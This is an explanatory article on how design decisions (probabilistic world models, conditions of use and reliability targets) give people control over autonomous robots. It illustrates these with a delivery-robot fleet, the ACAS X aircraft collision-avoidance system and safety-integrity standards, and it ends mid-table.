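# Human control over autonomous robots through design: models, conditions of use and reliability targets

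## What an autonomous robot decides, and what people decide for it

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and acts in them without a person approving each action. Examples include pavement delivery robots, driverless cars and some air-defence weapons. Before such a robot starts work, people decide how it represents the world, where and when it may operate, and how often it may fail. The study of human control through design examines how people make and check these decisions, how the decisions go wrong, and whether they leave anyone with enough control to be held responsible for what the robot does.

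There is no single agreed definition of a robot. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of a robot as a physical mechanism that moves within its environment and has a degree of autonomy. This definition excludes chatbots and voice assistants because they have no moving body, and 3D printers because they follow preprogrammed instructions whatever happens around them.

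A machine is usually autonomous only in particular functions. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun, for example, finds targets by itself with motion detectors but does not move, navigate or fire by itself (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). Some precision-guided munitions fly and detonate without help, but a person picks the target. Dahlmann and Dickow (2019), in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, conclude that robots are neither under complete human control nor fully autonomous, and they prefer to ask which functions the machine has taken over.

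In an invented example, a company runs 100 delivery robots in one town. They travel along the pavements at walking pace, and each crosses 50 streets a day. The fleet therefore makes 5,000 crossings a day, or about 1.8 million a year if it operates daily. No person approves these crossings. The company could have remote workers approve each one, but at 30 seconds per crossing this would take about 42 hours of work a day, or a little over five people on eight-hour shifts. Each worker would have to approve 120 crossings an hour and would probably give most of them little thought.

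### From sensor reading to movement

A robot's software repeats a cycle of sensing, estimating, planning and acting, typically many times a second. When a delivery robot is waiting at a kerb, for example, its cameras and range sensors measure its surroundings. The software uses these and earlier measurements to estimate where the robot is (engineers call this localization), where the nearest car is and how fast the car is moving. A planning program then compares the available actions, such as going, waiting or taking another route, by predicting the result of each. The robot carries out the chosen action, for example by turning its wheels, and the cycle starts again with new measurements.

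Military writers use a similar scheme, the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop. Firlej and Taeihagh explain that it can serve as a rough measure of autonomy, because a machine is more autonomous the less it depends on people in those four steps.

Errors enter at every step. A raindrop on the lens distorts a measurement, a wheel slips on wet paint, and a pedestrian who seemed to be walking away turns round. Araiza-Illan and colleagues list this uncertainty in perception, action and decision-making among the differences between robots and other AI systems, along with tighter limits on power and computing hardware.

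Small sensor errors can make a crossing unsafe. Suppose the street is 7 metres wide and the robot drives at 1.4 metres a second, so it needs 5 seconds to cross. Its sensors place an approaching car 60 metres away, moving at 10 metres a second. The car should arrive in 6 seconds, which leaves the robot a second to spare. But if both readings are off by 10 per cent, and the car is really 54 metres away and moving at 11 metres a second, it arrives in 4.9 seconds, while the robot is still in the road.

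A program that kept only its best estimate would send the robot out. A probabilistic model instead represents what may be true and what may happen next, with a probability for each possibility. The planning program can then weigh the chance that the car arrives first against the drawbacks of waiting. Someone must still decide in advance how small that chance has to be before the robot may go, because sensor data cannot supply that number.

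Probabilities also let the robot detect when its estimates are poor, so that it can slow down, stop or call for help. The roboticist Michael Milford puts great weight on this ability in a talk included in *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, the report by Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues on the 2023 seminar behind the later roadmap. He argues that in safety-critical work, a system that can assess its own performance will often be far better than a slightly more accurate one that cannot. Milford gives no measurements to support this judgement, but the street crossing example makes it plausible, because a robot that detects how uncertain its reading of the car is can wait.

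Even the robot's estimates depend on human choices. Sensors produce more data than a planning program can use, so engineers choose methods to merge and filter it. Dahlmann and Dickow, writing about military robots, point out that the choice of filter is critical for the result and can make it harder to say who is responsible. In the delivery fleet, a filter that discards brief, faint detections would prevent many needless stops, but it may also discard the detection of a child half hidden behind a parked van. An engineer chose that filter months before the robot reached the kerb, perhaps to reduce the needless stops.

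### Three design decisions and five roles

The company and its suppliers have to choose the fleet's probabilistic model. For instance, they have to decide whether the software should distinguish children from adults and what it should predict about a person standing at the kerb.

They also set the conditions of use, meaning the places, times, weather, tasks and people for which they approve the robot. For vehicles, engineers call these the operational design domain. The company might keep its robots off fast roads and bring them in when it snows.

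People also set the reliability target, which is the highest rate of a given failure they have decided to accept per hour, mile or action. For this fleet, the crossing is a natural unit. At 5,000 crossings a day, even a failure rate of one in 100,000 crossings would mean about one failure every 20 days.

These decisions do not all fall to the same person. Five roles cover most of them, and in the delivery fleet a typical decision for each might be:

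- The designer decides what the robot must take into account, for example that anyone within a metre of the kerb may step into the road.
- The developer turns the design into working software, and decides which recorded crossings to use for training and testing it.
- The manager decides where and when to put the robots to work, such as whether to open a new district this month.
- The operator supervises robots on the street, and decides whether to halt one that is behaving oddly.
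- The regulator decides whether the company may use public pavements at all, and what evidence it must produce first.

In a small company one person may be both designer and developer. Larger projects divide the work further, and Araiza-Illan and colleagues also list integrators, who fit components together, and auditors. They ask for accountability throughout a robot's life, meaning that decisions, actions and changes can be traced to specific people or organisations. An analysis of autonomous weapons in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, similarly treats control as a series of human judgements over a system's whole life, with developers, commanders and operators each making some of them. The commander's role is roughly that of the manager in a civilian fleet.

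### Control by design and control in use

People can control a robot by design or in use. Control by design is influence over the robot's behaviour through decisions that people make before anyone uses it. Control in use is the influence of the people who deploy, supervise or stop it. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a research group, proposed this distinction in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

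iPRAW looks for the same two things in design and in use. One is situational understanding: the operator grasps what is happening around the machine and what state the machine is in. The other is a set of options for intervention. In the delivery fleet, design supplies a screen that shows why a robot has stopped, and in use an operator looks at the screen and acts on it. The operator need not understand the software, on iPRAW's account, but the design must let the operator see why the system produced a particular outcome.

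How much of each kind of control a machine needs depends on what it is doing. The iPRAW panel compares two weapons that both select and engage targets without human intervention. The first only shoots down incoming munitions, and the panel thinks that design plus continued supervision could give people meaningful control over it. The second also fires back at the source of the attack, so someone must understand the situation there and make a legal judgement before the weapon uses force. The control a delivery robot needs also varies by task, though the difference is milder. Crossing at a traffic light may need little beyond good design, but crossing in front of an ambulance crew at work calls for a person's judgement about that street at that moment.

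According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019), a supervisor who is to control a robot in use needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so, such as a communication link. The delivery robot is in the road for 5 seconds, so an operator who takes 4 seconds to look at the right screen and understand it has only 1 second left to act. The fleet's safety during the crossing therefore depends mostly on what people decided beforehand.

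Organisations disagree about what control by design should achieve. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) holds that people can exercise control over a weapon through its technical design and programming, and that these decisions must make lawful use possible in the expected circumstances. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2019), a group of scholars, holds that the design must make a weapon incapable of operating without meaningful human control, so that a person is still in control when it is used. ICRAC also places ultimate responsibility in the specific context of use. A delivery robot that drives well on its own would partly meet the Assembly's standard, but to come near ICRAC's it would at least have to stop whenever it lost contact with its operator.

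Firlej and Taeihagh make a somewhat different distinction, between direct and indirect control. They compared United States policy on autonomous weapons with policy on automated vehicles, and sorted the forms of control they found by who performs the task and who can step in. The last column applies their scheme to the delivery fleet.

| Form of control | Who performs the task | Who can intervene | In the delivery fleet |
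|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: human in the loop | Person | Person | A worker steers the robot across the street |
| Direct: human on the loop | System | Person | An attendant walks behind with a stop button |
| Direct: remote control | System or person | Person | A worker in a control room takes over by radio |
| Indirect: design control as default | System | System or person | Tested software halts the robot when a sensor fails |
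| Indirect: "ethical code" | System | System | A rule written in advance governs what the robot does when it cannot avoid a collision |

Direct control and control in use overlap but are not identical. A manager who keeps the fleet indoors during a storm exercises control in use without operating any robot. The stop button gives direct control only because a designer included it. Firlej and Taeihagh accept that direct control depends on design in this way, and say that it now works together with design features as part of one system.

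The scheme also leaves open whether a given form of control is any good. Firlej and Taeihagh describe a weapon whose operator can veto an attack but has very little time to do so, and ask whether a human really controls it. They also quote a United States delegation, which said that an operator exercises little judgement over the use of force when only pressing a button by reflex to approve whatever strikes the weapon recommends. The worker who has to approve 120 crossings an hour would be in much the same position. The study rests on public documents from 2012 to 2018, so it is evidence of what officials meant by control but does not test how operators behave.

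The phrase "meaningful human control" arose in the debate on autonomous weapons. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, trace it to two premises: that force applied by a machine without any human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them, without understanding, does not really control anything. The phrase has since spread to vehicles and other robots, where it means control good enough to make people rightly responsible for what a system does. Scholars dispute its exact conditions, including tracking, which requires the system to respond to relevant human reasons, and tracing, which requires its behaviour to lead back to a person who understands the system and their own responsibility.

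### Decisions in rounds

In practice, each time the company chooses a model, the conditions of use or a reliability target, it has to reconsider the other two. Araiza-Illan and colleagues describe making a robot as an "ongoing repeated cycle" in which experience from deployment leads to changes in the design.

Suppose the manager of the delivery fleet extends its hours into the evening, so that one crossing in ten happens after dark. The developers trained the robots mostly on daylight recordings, and the robots fail ten times as often in the dark. If the daytime failure rate counts as 1, the new overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. Failures per crossing have nearly doubled, although daytime crossings are as safe as before.

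If the fleet was only just meeting its target, the model, the conditions of use or the target has to change. The developers can collect recordings made at night and retrain the model on them, which calls for new tests. The manager can limit evening work to well-lit streets. The company can also ask the regulator for a looser target, but the regulator may refuse.

A software update can start another round of decisions even if the robot's hours and streets stay the same. Araiza-Illan and colleagues recommend that an independent organisation verify a robot prototype before release, but they note that over-the-air updates can significantly change how a vehicle drives. The robots on the street may then behave differently from the prototype that the organisation verified. The roadmap therefore recommends that designers decide early who may change the hardware and software after release, and that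 they make someone accountable for every change.

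## Choosing the robot's model of the world

To set a sensible reliability target for street crossings, the delivery company has to estimate how often a crossing will go wrong. This requires a probabilistic model of the street, the traffic and the robot's sensors. The designers and developers have to choose which situations the model distinguishes and what it assumes about how often the sensors err, how the robot and other road users move, and which errors are independent. They also have to decide how bad each outcome would be and how cautious the robot should be when it is unsure. Two robots with identical cameras and wheels can behave quite differently at the same kerb if their designers made different choices.

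### States, sensors and motion

Engineers call a description of everything the planning program will take into account a "state". For the delivery robot, a state might consist of the distance and speed of the nearest vehicle, the light level, and whether anyone is standing at the kerb. Designers have to limit what they include because each added item multiplies the number of states. With 20 bands of distance, 10 bands of speed, 3 levels of light and a person either present or absent, there are 1,200 states. Adding the distance and speed of a second vehicle raises this to 240,000.

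A robot cannot plan for anything its designers leave out of its model of the world. For example, the software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 did not account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

The sensor model gives the probability of each possible reading in each state. *Logic, Probability and Action* (Belle, 2020) uses the example of a sonar pointed at a wall, where the sonar's readings scatter around the true distance in a bell curve. The error can be larger in some conditions, such as the cold. The delivery robot's simpler detector reports either "clear" or "vehicle". It misses 1 per cent of approaching vehicles and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of empty streets.

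The motion model gives the probability of each possible outcome of an action. *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) divides a robot's surroundings into regions. For each command, such as "turn left", it gives the probability that the robot ends up in each neighbouring region, and it notes that engineers can obtain these probabilities from experiments. A motion model for a street must also cover other people. In the delivery example, if the robot crosses in front of a vehicle it has not detected, a collision follows 10 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the driver brakes, or the vehicle passes just before or after the robot.

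Belle also raises the question of which information about its surroundings the robot needs and which only the designer needs. The planning program uses the detector's miss rate, but only the developers need to know that they measured it on 1,000 recordings and what time of day they made them.

### Bayes' rule at the kerb

The robot is waiting at a busy street where, at any moment, a vehicle is coming with probability 0.1. The detector reports "clear". Bayes' rule gives the probability that a vehicle is coming all the same:

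P(vehicle | clear) = P(clear | vehicle) × P(vehicle) / P(clear)

The vertical bar means "given". The detector reports "clear" if it misses an oncoming vehicle, which has probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or if the street is empty and it raises no false alarm, which has probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The probability that a vehicle is coming given a "clear" report is therefore 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.855), or about 0.00117. One in ten crossings in front of an undetected vehicle ends in a collision, so the collision risk after a "clear" report is about 1.17 in 10,000.

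The robot can also look a second time. If the two looks err independently, the probability that the street is occupied and both looks miss it is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, and the probability that the street is empty and both looks report this correctly is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95. After two "clear" reports, the collision risk is 1.23 in a million.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.1, which describes the street and not the detector. On a quiet street where a vehicle is coming 1 per cent of the time, the collision risk after a single "clear" is 1.06 in 100,000, about eleven times lower than on the busy one. If the developers measured traffic on quiet streets and the manager then opens a busy district, the robots will underestimate the risk about elevenfold, even though the detector works as well as before.

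### Pricing a collision in minutes

Bayes' rule gives the robot a probability but no decision. To get a decision, engineers often describe the problem as a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- a set of states, s
- a set of actions, a
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- costs C(s, a) for taking action a in state s

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. Ding and colleagues explicitly make this assumption for their robot. It would fail for a delivery robot whose wheels lose grip as they wear, unless the designers included wear in the state.

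The aim is to find the action with the lowest expected total cost. If J(s) stands for the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, then

J(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × J(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The best action is the one for which the immediate cost plus the average future cost is smallest. J appears on both sides, so a computer usually starts from the end, where no future costs remain, and works backwards one step at a time. Engineers call this method dynamic programming.

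The robot at the kerb has a further difficulty, because it does not know which state it is in. A partially observable Markov decision process adds the probability O(s′, o) of getting the reading o in state s′. The robot then keeps a belief b, which is a probability for every state, and after each action and reading it computes a new one:

b′(s′) = O(s′, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) × b(s) / P(o)

The sum runs over all earlier states s, and dividing by P(o), the overall probability of the reading, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule again, extended to allow for changes in the world since the last update. The robot now chooses its action according to its belief.

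Suppose a second look takes one minute and the company decides that a collision is as bad as 10,000 minutes of delay, or about a week. After one "clear", crossing at once has an expected loss of 10,000 × 0.000117 = 1.17 minutes. Looking again takes 1 minute, and the remaining collision risk adds about 0.01 minutes. The second look also raises an alarm about one time in 20, and if the robot then waits another minute, this adds 0.05 minutes on average. The total is about 1.06 minutes, so the robot looks again. If the company had equated a collision with 5,000 minutes of delay, crossing at once would have an expected loss of only 0.58 minutes, and the robot would cross. The two options are equally good when a collision is equated with roughly 9,100 minutes.

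If all 5,000 of the fleet's daily crossings were like this one, the robots that look once would have more than one collision every two days. The robots that look twice would have one about every 160 days, but the fleet would spend about 83 hours a day waiting. Halving a single cost figure is enough to make the robots look once instead of twice. That figure determines how many people the robots may endanger to save time, so the choice should not be left to whichever developer writes the planning program, even though it looks like a technical setting.

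Designers can avoid assigning a numerical penalty to a collision by giving the robot a different aim. Ding and colleagues have it maximise the probability of completing a task correctly, for example reaching a place while never entering certain regions, and they compute that probability with methods from probabilistic model checking. But with this aim and no deadline, a robot at the kerb would keep looking almost indefinitely, since each further "clear" reading slightly lowers the computed risk. The designers would have to add a time limit, and choosing that limit would again mean trading safety against delay.

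### Two looks into the same sun

The figure of 1.23 in a million assumes that errors in the two looks are independent. But if the sun is low and shining straight into the camera, a detector that misses a vehicle on the first look will probably miss it again a minute later. In the extreme case, where the second report always repeats the first, the second look takes a minute and adds no information. The true collision risk is then still 1.17 in 10,000, about 95 times the computed risk.

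The computed figure is also too low when the errors are weakly linked. If only one miss in ten has a lasting cause such as glare, and the rest are independent, the risk after two "clear" reports is 13 in a million, about eleven times the computed figure.

Ding and colleagues also assume independence, which they consider reasonable when the robot takes longer to travel than the observed property takes to change. For example, a full parking space may be free by the time the robot returns. Glare can last an hour, so two looks a minute apart do not meet this condition. The designers could make low sun part of the state, with its own miss rate, or use radar for the second look, since glare does not affect it. If they use radar, they would need to check that it does not share another weakness with the camera, such as heavy rain.

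### Chance, ignorance and caution

Some of the robot's uncertainty comes from chance. A driver 200 metres away may turn into a side street, and another look at the car now will not show whether that will happen. Other uncertainty comes from ignorance of facts that are already fixed, such as whether a vehicle is hidden behind the parked van, which a better sensor or position could reveal. The developers may also not know the probabilities themselves, such as how often the detector misses vehicles.

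Distinguishing these kinds of uncertainty is useful because they call for different remedies. The robot can leave more room if the future is uncertain and look again if the present is uncertain. If the miss rate is uncertain, the developers need more test data, and the robot cannot compensate for missing data by looking more carefully.

Suppose the developers tested the detector on 1,000 recordings of approaching vehicles and it missed 10. Their best estimate of the miss rate is 1 per cent, but the result is also compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. The collision risk after one "clear" then lies between 0.58 and 2.1 in 10,000. If a collision is counted as 10,000 minutes, the robot should cross at once at the lower risk and look again at the higher one. More recordings would narrow the range, but recordings made only at midday would narrow it only for midday. The formal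 language that Belle surveys lets designers state such a range without committing to a single probability distribution that they cannot justify.

Designers also have to choose how cautious the robot should be about risk. A robot that minimises expected loss treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 10,000 minutes the same as the certain loss of one minute, and some designers will want more caution. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a robot judge each action by the low end of its possible safety margins. The designers choose a small fraction, α, and for each action the robot predicts a margin that the real one should fall below in at most that fraction of cases. The robot may take the action only if this predicted margin is above zero. Otherwise, it must fall back on something safe, such as staying where it is.

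At the kerb, the margin could be the time to spare before a car arrives. Suppose the best estimate is 1 second, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds. In the worst 1 per cent of cases the margin is 0.07 seconds or less, and in the worst 0.5 per cent the car arrives at least 0.03 seconds too early. The robot would therefore go if α were set at 1 per cent but wait if it were set at 0.5 per cent.

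### ACAS X, a model that designers retuned nine times

Aircraft engineers faced the same trade-off between collisions and needless caution when they set out to replace the existing Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes TCAS's logic as a large set of if-then rules. The rules are based on the assumption that both aircraft will keep flying in a straight line and that the pilot will respond after five seconds.

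Pilots do not always respond like that. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed an air traffic controller's opposite instruction. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) says that TCAS would have prevented the collision if it had detected that one crew was not complying and reversed its advice to the other. TCAS also alerted pilots too often. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that more than 80 per cent of its alerts came during normal operations.

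The United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a successor, ACAS X, in 2009. The airliner version still only advises pilots, but another version, ACAS Xu, is for unmanned aircraft. Instead of its predecessor's rules, ACAS X uses a table of numbers that a computer calculates in advance from a Markov decision process.

For advice to climb or descend, the designers described each encounter with five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advice, and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated horizontally. They represented horizontal movement only by that time, which keeps the number of states manageable. Kochenderfer and colleagues put the number at up to 10 million. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), the unmanned version has five tables, one for each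 possible previous advice, and each covers nearly 90 million encounter states.

In the motion model, the other aircraft speeds up or slows down at random, with small changes more likely than large ones. The pilot's delay is also random. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer explain in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that logic optimised for a pilot who always responds the same way can become less safe when a real pilot behaves differently.

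The designers then set a very large penalty for a near mid-air collision, which they define as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. They set small penalties for issuing, strengthening or reversing advice. In 2012, an ordinary desktop computer took about 10 minutes to compute a table from these inputs using dynamic programming. The table lists the expected penalty of each piece of advice in every state.

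Some of the resulting behaviour surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft approach at nearly the same altitude, ACAS X often delays its advice because it is not yet clear which one will end up higher, and early advice might be wrong and have to be reversed. This delay follows from the motion model and the penalty for reversing advice, not from a rule that someone wrote.

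In flight, the system updates its estimate of both aircraft's positions and speeds every second. It keeps several weighted possibilities, averages the costs in the table over them, and gives the advice with the lowest average. The table comes from a calculation that treats positions as known, so uncertainty is considered only when the costs are averaged. This shortcut is fast and suits an aircraft that gets new measurements every second. It would suit the delivery robot less well, because it assumes that all uncertainty will be gone by the next step. It therefore cannot distinguish a second look that would bring new information from one that would not because the camera still faces the same low sun.

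Holland and colleagues describe how the team then corrected the table over fifteen months and nine versions. The team measured safety by simulating millions of encounters from a separate, more detailed encounter model, which researchers had built from nine months of radar recordings in United States airspace. They measured nuisance alerts by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had alerted pilots near busy airports.

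The first version was safer than TCAS but hardly usable. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalties for reversals and for alerts in general, and made the penalty for a second reversal infinite. They also added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. The table below compares the first and last versions with TCAS, and includes both figures where Holland and colleagues give two different ones for the same result.

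| Measure, compared with TCAS | First version | Ninth version |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals of advice | Nearly five times as many | 65 or 68 per cent fewer |
| Advice to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54 per cent more | 53 per cent fewer |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | More | 28 per cent fewer |
| All alerts | Fewer | 50 or 59 per cent fewer |

The ninth version did slightly worse than TCAS on one measure. It strengthened its advice 6 per cent more often, because it tends to start with the mildest advice that looks safe.

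ACAS X reduced collision risk by 59 per cent relative to TCAS. For every 1,000 simulated encounters that would have been near collisions with no system on board, 36 were still near collisions with TCAS and about 15 with ACAS X. ACAS X's own advice caused more than half of those 15. The team examined such cases especially closely.

The size of the improvement depends on the version and on the encounters in the test. A year earlier, Kochenderfer and colleagues had put the reduction in collision risk at 47 per cent in one passage and 54 per cent in another. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports reductions of 17 to 54 per cent across several large sets of encounters. All these results favour ACAS X, but they come from simulations, so they compare it with TCAS under particular encounter models and do not directly measure real collisions. In September 2018 RTCA, the United States body that sets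 standards for such equipment, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS.

The engineers had to strike a balance between safety and nuisance that met other parties' needs. Katz and colleagues list the FAA, a European air traffic research programme, potential vendors and pilots' associations among these parties, and describe methods for working out the trade-off that such parties want. The delivery company could likewise consult residents, drivers, the regulator and its own customers about the figure of 10,000 minutes.

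### When the robot learns its behaviour

In many newer robots, developers do not write down states, transition probabilities or penalties. A vision-language-action model, for example, is a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "bring this parcel to number 12", and outputs movements. Developers typically train it on recordings of people steering robots through similar tasks. Nobody can inspect such a network and find the penalty for a collision, but people still make comparable choices when they select the training data, the objective and the limits on the robot's actions.

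The data determine much of what the sensor and motion models would otherwise specify. If the recordings contain few crossings in low sun, the network can learn little about them, and developers won't find the gap by reading its code. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest combining demonstrations of how people would like a robot to move with records of when people stepped in to correct it. The robot would then favour movements that resemble the demonstrations and that people would probably not correct. They warn that the result depends on which people took part and how the developers collected their feedback. A delivery robot that learned only from young, fast walkers might cut in front of an old man with a stick.

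A robot that learns by trial and error needs a great many trials, some of which end in crashes, so developers often train it in simulation. Somebody therefore still has to choose a model, the one inside the simulator. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) describes how controllers that work in simulation can fail on real machines because the simulated physics differs from real physics. A common remedy is to train first on simulated data and then on a smaller amount of real data, but this does not always work well enough.

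The objective is what the training process rewards. If the developers train the network to imitate human drivers, it will learn their attitude to risk as well as their skill, including any habit of squeezing through small gaps. If they use reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and receives a numerical reward, they have to choose the rewards, which again means setting a penalty for collisions. A penalty of 5,000 for a collision and 1 for each minute of delay would teach the robot at the busy kerb to cross after one look, the same behaviour that the explicit calculation produced. El Mabsout adds that turning desired behaviour into rewards is difficult, and that robots trained on the same rewards can still behave differently.

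People can inspect limits on actions more easily because they can set them outside the network. The company might cap the robot's speed near pedestrians or the force of any contact. Pagliarani and colleagues express a force limit as a margin, 1 minus the predicted force divided by the highest allowed force. If the limit is 150 newtons and the robot predicts a contact of 120, the margin is 0.2. A negative margin means that the predicted force exceeds the limit. The appropriate limit depends on who might be hit and where on the body. Pagliarani and colleagues also caution against relying on such limits alone. If the network keeps proposing unsafe movements, a filter that acts only at the last moment may step in abruptly or have no safe action left. They want safety to shape the learned behaviour from the start. Their proposed framework still needs testing with real users.

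ACAS X offers a way to use a neural network while keeping more of the design choices visible. Researchers have trained networks to reproduce its tables in much less memory. People can still examine the states, probabilities and costs behind the tables, and engineers can check the network against simple requirements, for example that it always advises climbing when both aircraft are level and the other one is below. Katz and colleagues say that methods that learn the whole avoidance strategy by reinforcement are often brittle and need careful tuning to be safe. A delivery robot that learns from video is even harder to check, because an engineer cannot easily define "a child is about to run out" in terms of pixels.

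### How a wrong model shows itself

The most direct sign that a model is inaccurate is that events happen more or less often than it predicts. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend checking a robot's confidence against its observed accuracy. If the designers set α at 1 per cent, for example, the real safety margin should fall below the predicted bound in no more than about 1 trial in 100.

The delivery company could apply this check to vehicles that turn up during a crossing after two "clear" reports. If all 5,000 daily crossings are at busy streets and the looks are independent, this should happen about once every 16 days. If one crossing in ten takes place in low sun, where the second look adds nothing, it will happen about four or five times a week. The company would notice the difference within days, probably before the first collision, since only one in ten of these crossings ends in a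 collision. But the robots must record these vehicles some other way, perhaps with a rear camera or a radar, because the detector that missed them will not have logged them.

An average over all conditions can hide situations that the model represents poorly. In early tests, ACAS X issued 40 per cent fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but 38 per cent more when aircraft were approaching parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues traced the increase to the motion model. The designers had not modelled parallel approaches explicitly, because aircraft fly close together on purpose during them and the risk is small unless someone makes a mistake. The team later developed a separate table for these approaches.

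A model can also be too cautious, causing needless stops and detours. These are easy to overlook in a safety review because nobody gets hurt, but people may start to ignore or switch off a system that interrupts them without reason. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether a robot's extra caution goes away once its uncertainty does. A delivery robot that slows down in fog and is still moving slowly an hour after the fog has lifted would fail that test.

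Simulations that share the assumptions of the robot's model will tend to confirm it. The ACAS X team reduced this risk by computing the advice table from a simple motion model and testing it on encounters from radar data. Flight trials still revealed further problems. Katz and colleagues report that the developers flew 279 scripted encounters and later ran a nine-month evaluation across the United States, which led to changes in the traffic alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft. Sensor errors in flight are also not always independent. When the system estimates another aircraft's direction from its radio signal, an error at one moment tends to persist into the next.

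In the delivery fleet, the developers would have to sort the vehicles the detector missed by time of day and direction of travel to notice the effect of low sun. With the figures above, more than 90 per cent of these misses would occur in the tenth of crossings made into the glare. The developers could then give the detector a separate miss rate for low sun. Until they had measured that rate, the manager could keep the robots off streets that face the sun when it is low.

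## Setting how often the robot may fail

To judge whether the robots are safe enough, the company needs a reliability target as well as the detector's miss rate. The target cannot be zero collisions, because a fleet that crosses streets will eventually have one. Miracchi (2021), in *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control*, makes the same point about weapons, saying that human control over a machine cannot require the machine to be infallible.

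### From a list of harms to a number

Engineers usually start by listing what could go wrong. In the delivery fleet, a car might hit a robot in the road, a robot might knock over a pedestrian or block the pavement for a wheelchair user, or a battery might catch fire. For each harm, the company estimates how severe it would be and how often the robots are exposed to it. It then chooses a tolerable rate and divides that rate among the possible causes.

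The robots make 1.825 million crossings a year. Suppose most collisions only wreck the robot, but one in 50 seriously injures somebody, such as a driver who swerves. If the company decides to tolerate one serious injury in 25 years, it can accept 50 collisions in that time, or 2 a year. That is about 1.1 per million crossings, which the company rounds down to a target of 1 in a million. A target of 1 in 100,000 would mean about 18 collisions a year and a serious injury every two or three years.

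The developers then divide the target among the causes of a collision:

| Cause | Collisions allowed per million crossings |
|---|---|
| The robot fails to detect a vehicle | 0.6 |
| The robot stalls in the road | 0.2 |
| The robot is wrong about its own position | 0.1 |
| Reserve for causes nobody has listed | 0.1 |

Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* describes the same calculation for industrial equipment. Engineers add up the failure rates of all the components in a safety function, and the sum must stay below the limit.

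On the busy street of the earlier example, a robot that looks twice has 1.23 collisions per million crossings, about double the allowance for missed vehicles. On the quiet street, the same calculation gives 0.11. The fleet therefore stays within the allowance only if errors in the two looks are independent and no more than about 44 per cent of its crossings are on busy streets.

Suppose a robot's motor stalls in mid-road once in 50,000 crossings. A remote operator usually drives the robot clear, so a vehicle hits only one stalled robot in 100. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.2 collisions per million crossings, which just meets the target.

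Engineers often draw such calculations as a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a harm and works down to the combinations of events that could cause it. They add the probabilities of alternative causes when those probabilities are small, and multiply the probabilities of independent events that must happen together. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for makers of large aircraft, warns that failures may not be independent in practice and calls for specific studies to check whether they are.

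### Crossings, hours and miles

The same target looks very different in different units. If each robot works 10 hours and travels 12 miles a day, one collision per million crossings equals about one per 200,000 working hours, or one per 240,000 miles. But the robots spend only about 2,500 hours a year in the road, so the target is also one collision per 1,400 hours of exposure to traffic.

The unit also determines which changes count as improvements. If the manager adds long pavement routes that double the mileage without adding crossings, collisions per mile fall by half, although crossing the road is no safer. If the manager doubles the number of crossings, the fleet can still meet its target per crossing while having nearly 4 collisions a year. A target per crossing is useful to the robot's designers, but residents may also want a limit on the yearly total.

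The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that airline accidents can similarly be counted per million flights, departures or flight hours. It prefers hours because time of exposure to risk "relates best to our lives". But hourly rates can be misleading when the danger is mostly in take-off and landing. If an aircraft has one accident per 10 million flights regardless of distance, its hourly rate is ten times lower on ten-hour flights than on one-hour flights, although the risk per trip is the same.

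### Integrity levels and performance levels

Industrial engineers usually take a target from a standard scale rather than inventing one for each machine. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level applies to a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when someone opens the gate to its cell. Makers of industrial robots also use the five performance levels (PLs) of ISO 13849-1, from a to e. Both scales limit the number of dangerous failures per hour, which are failures that leave the safety function unable to do its job.

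| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | PL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | none | a |
| 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 | b |
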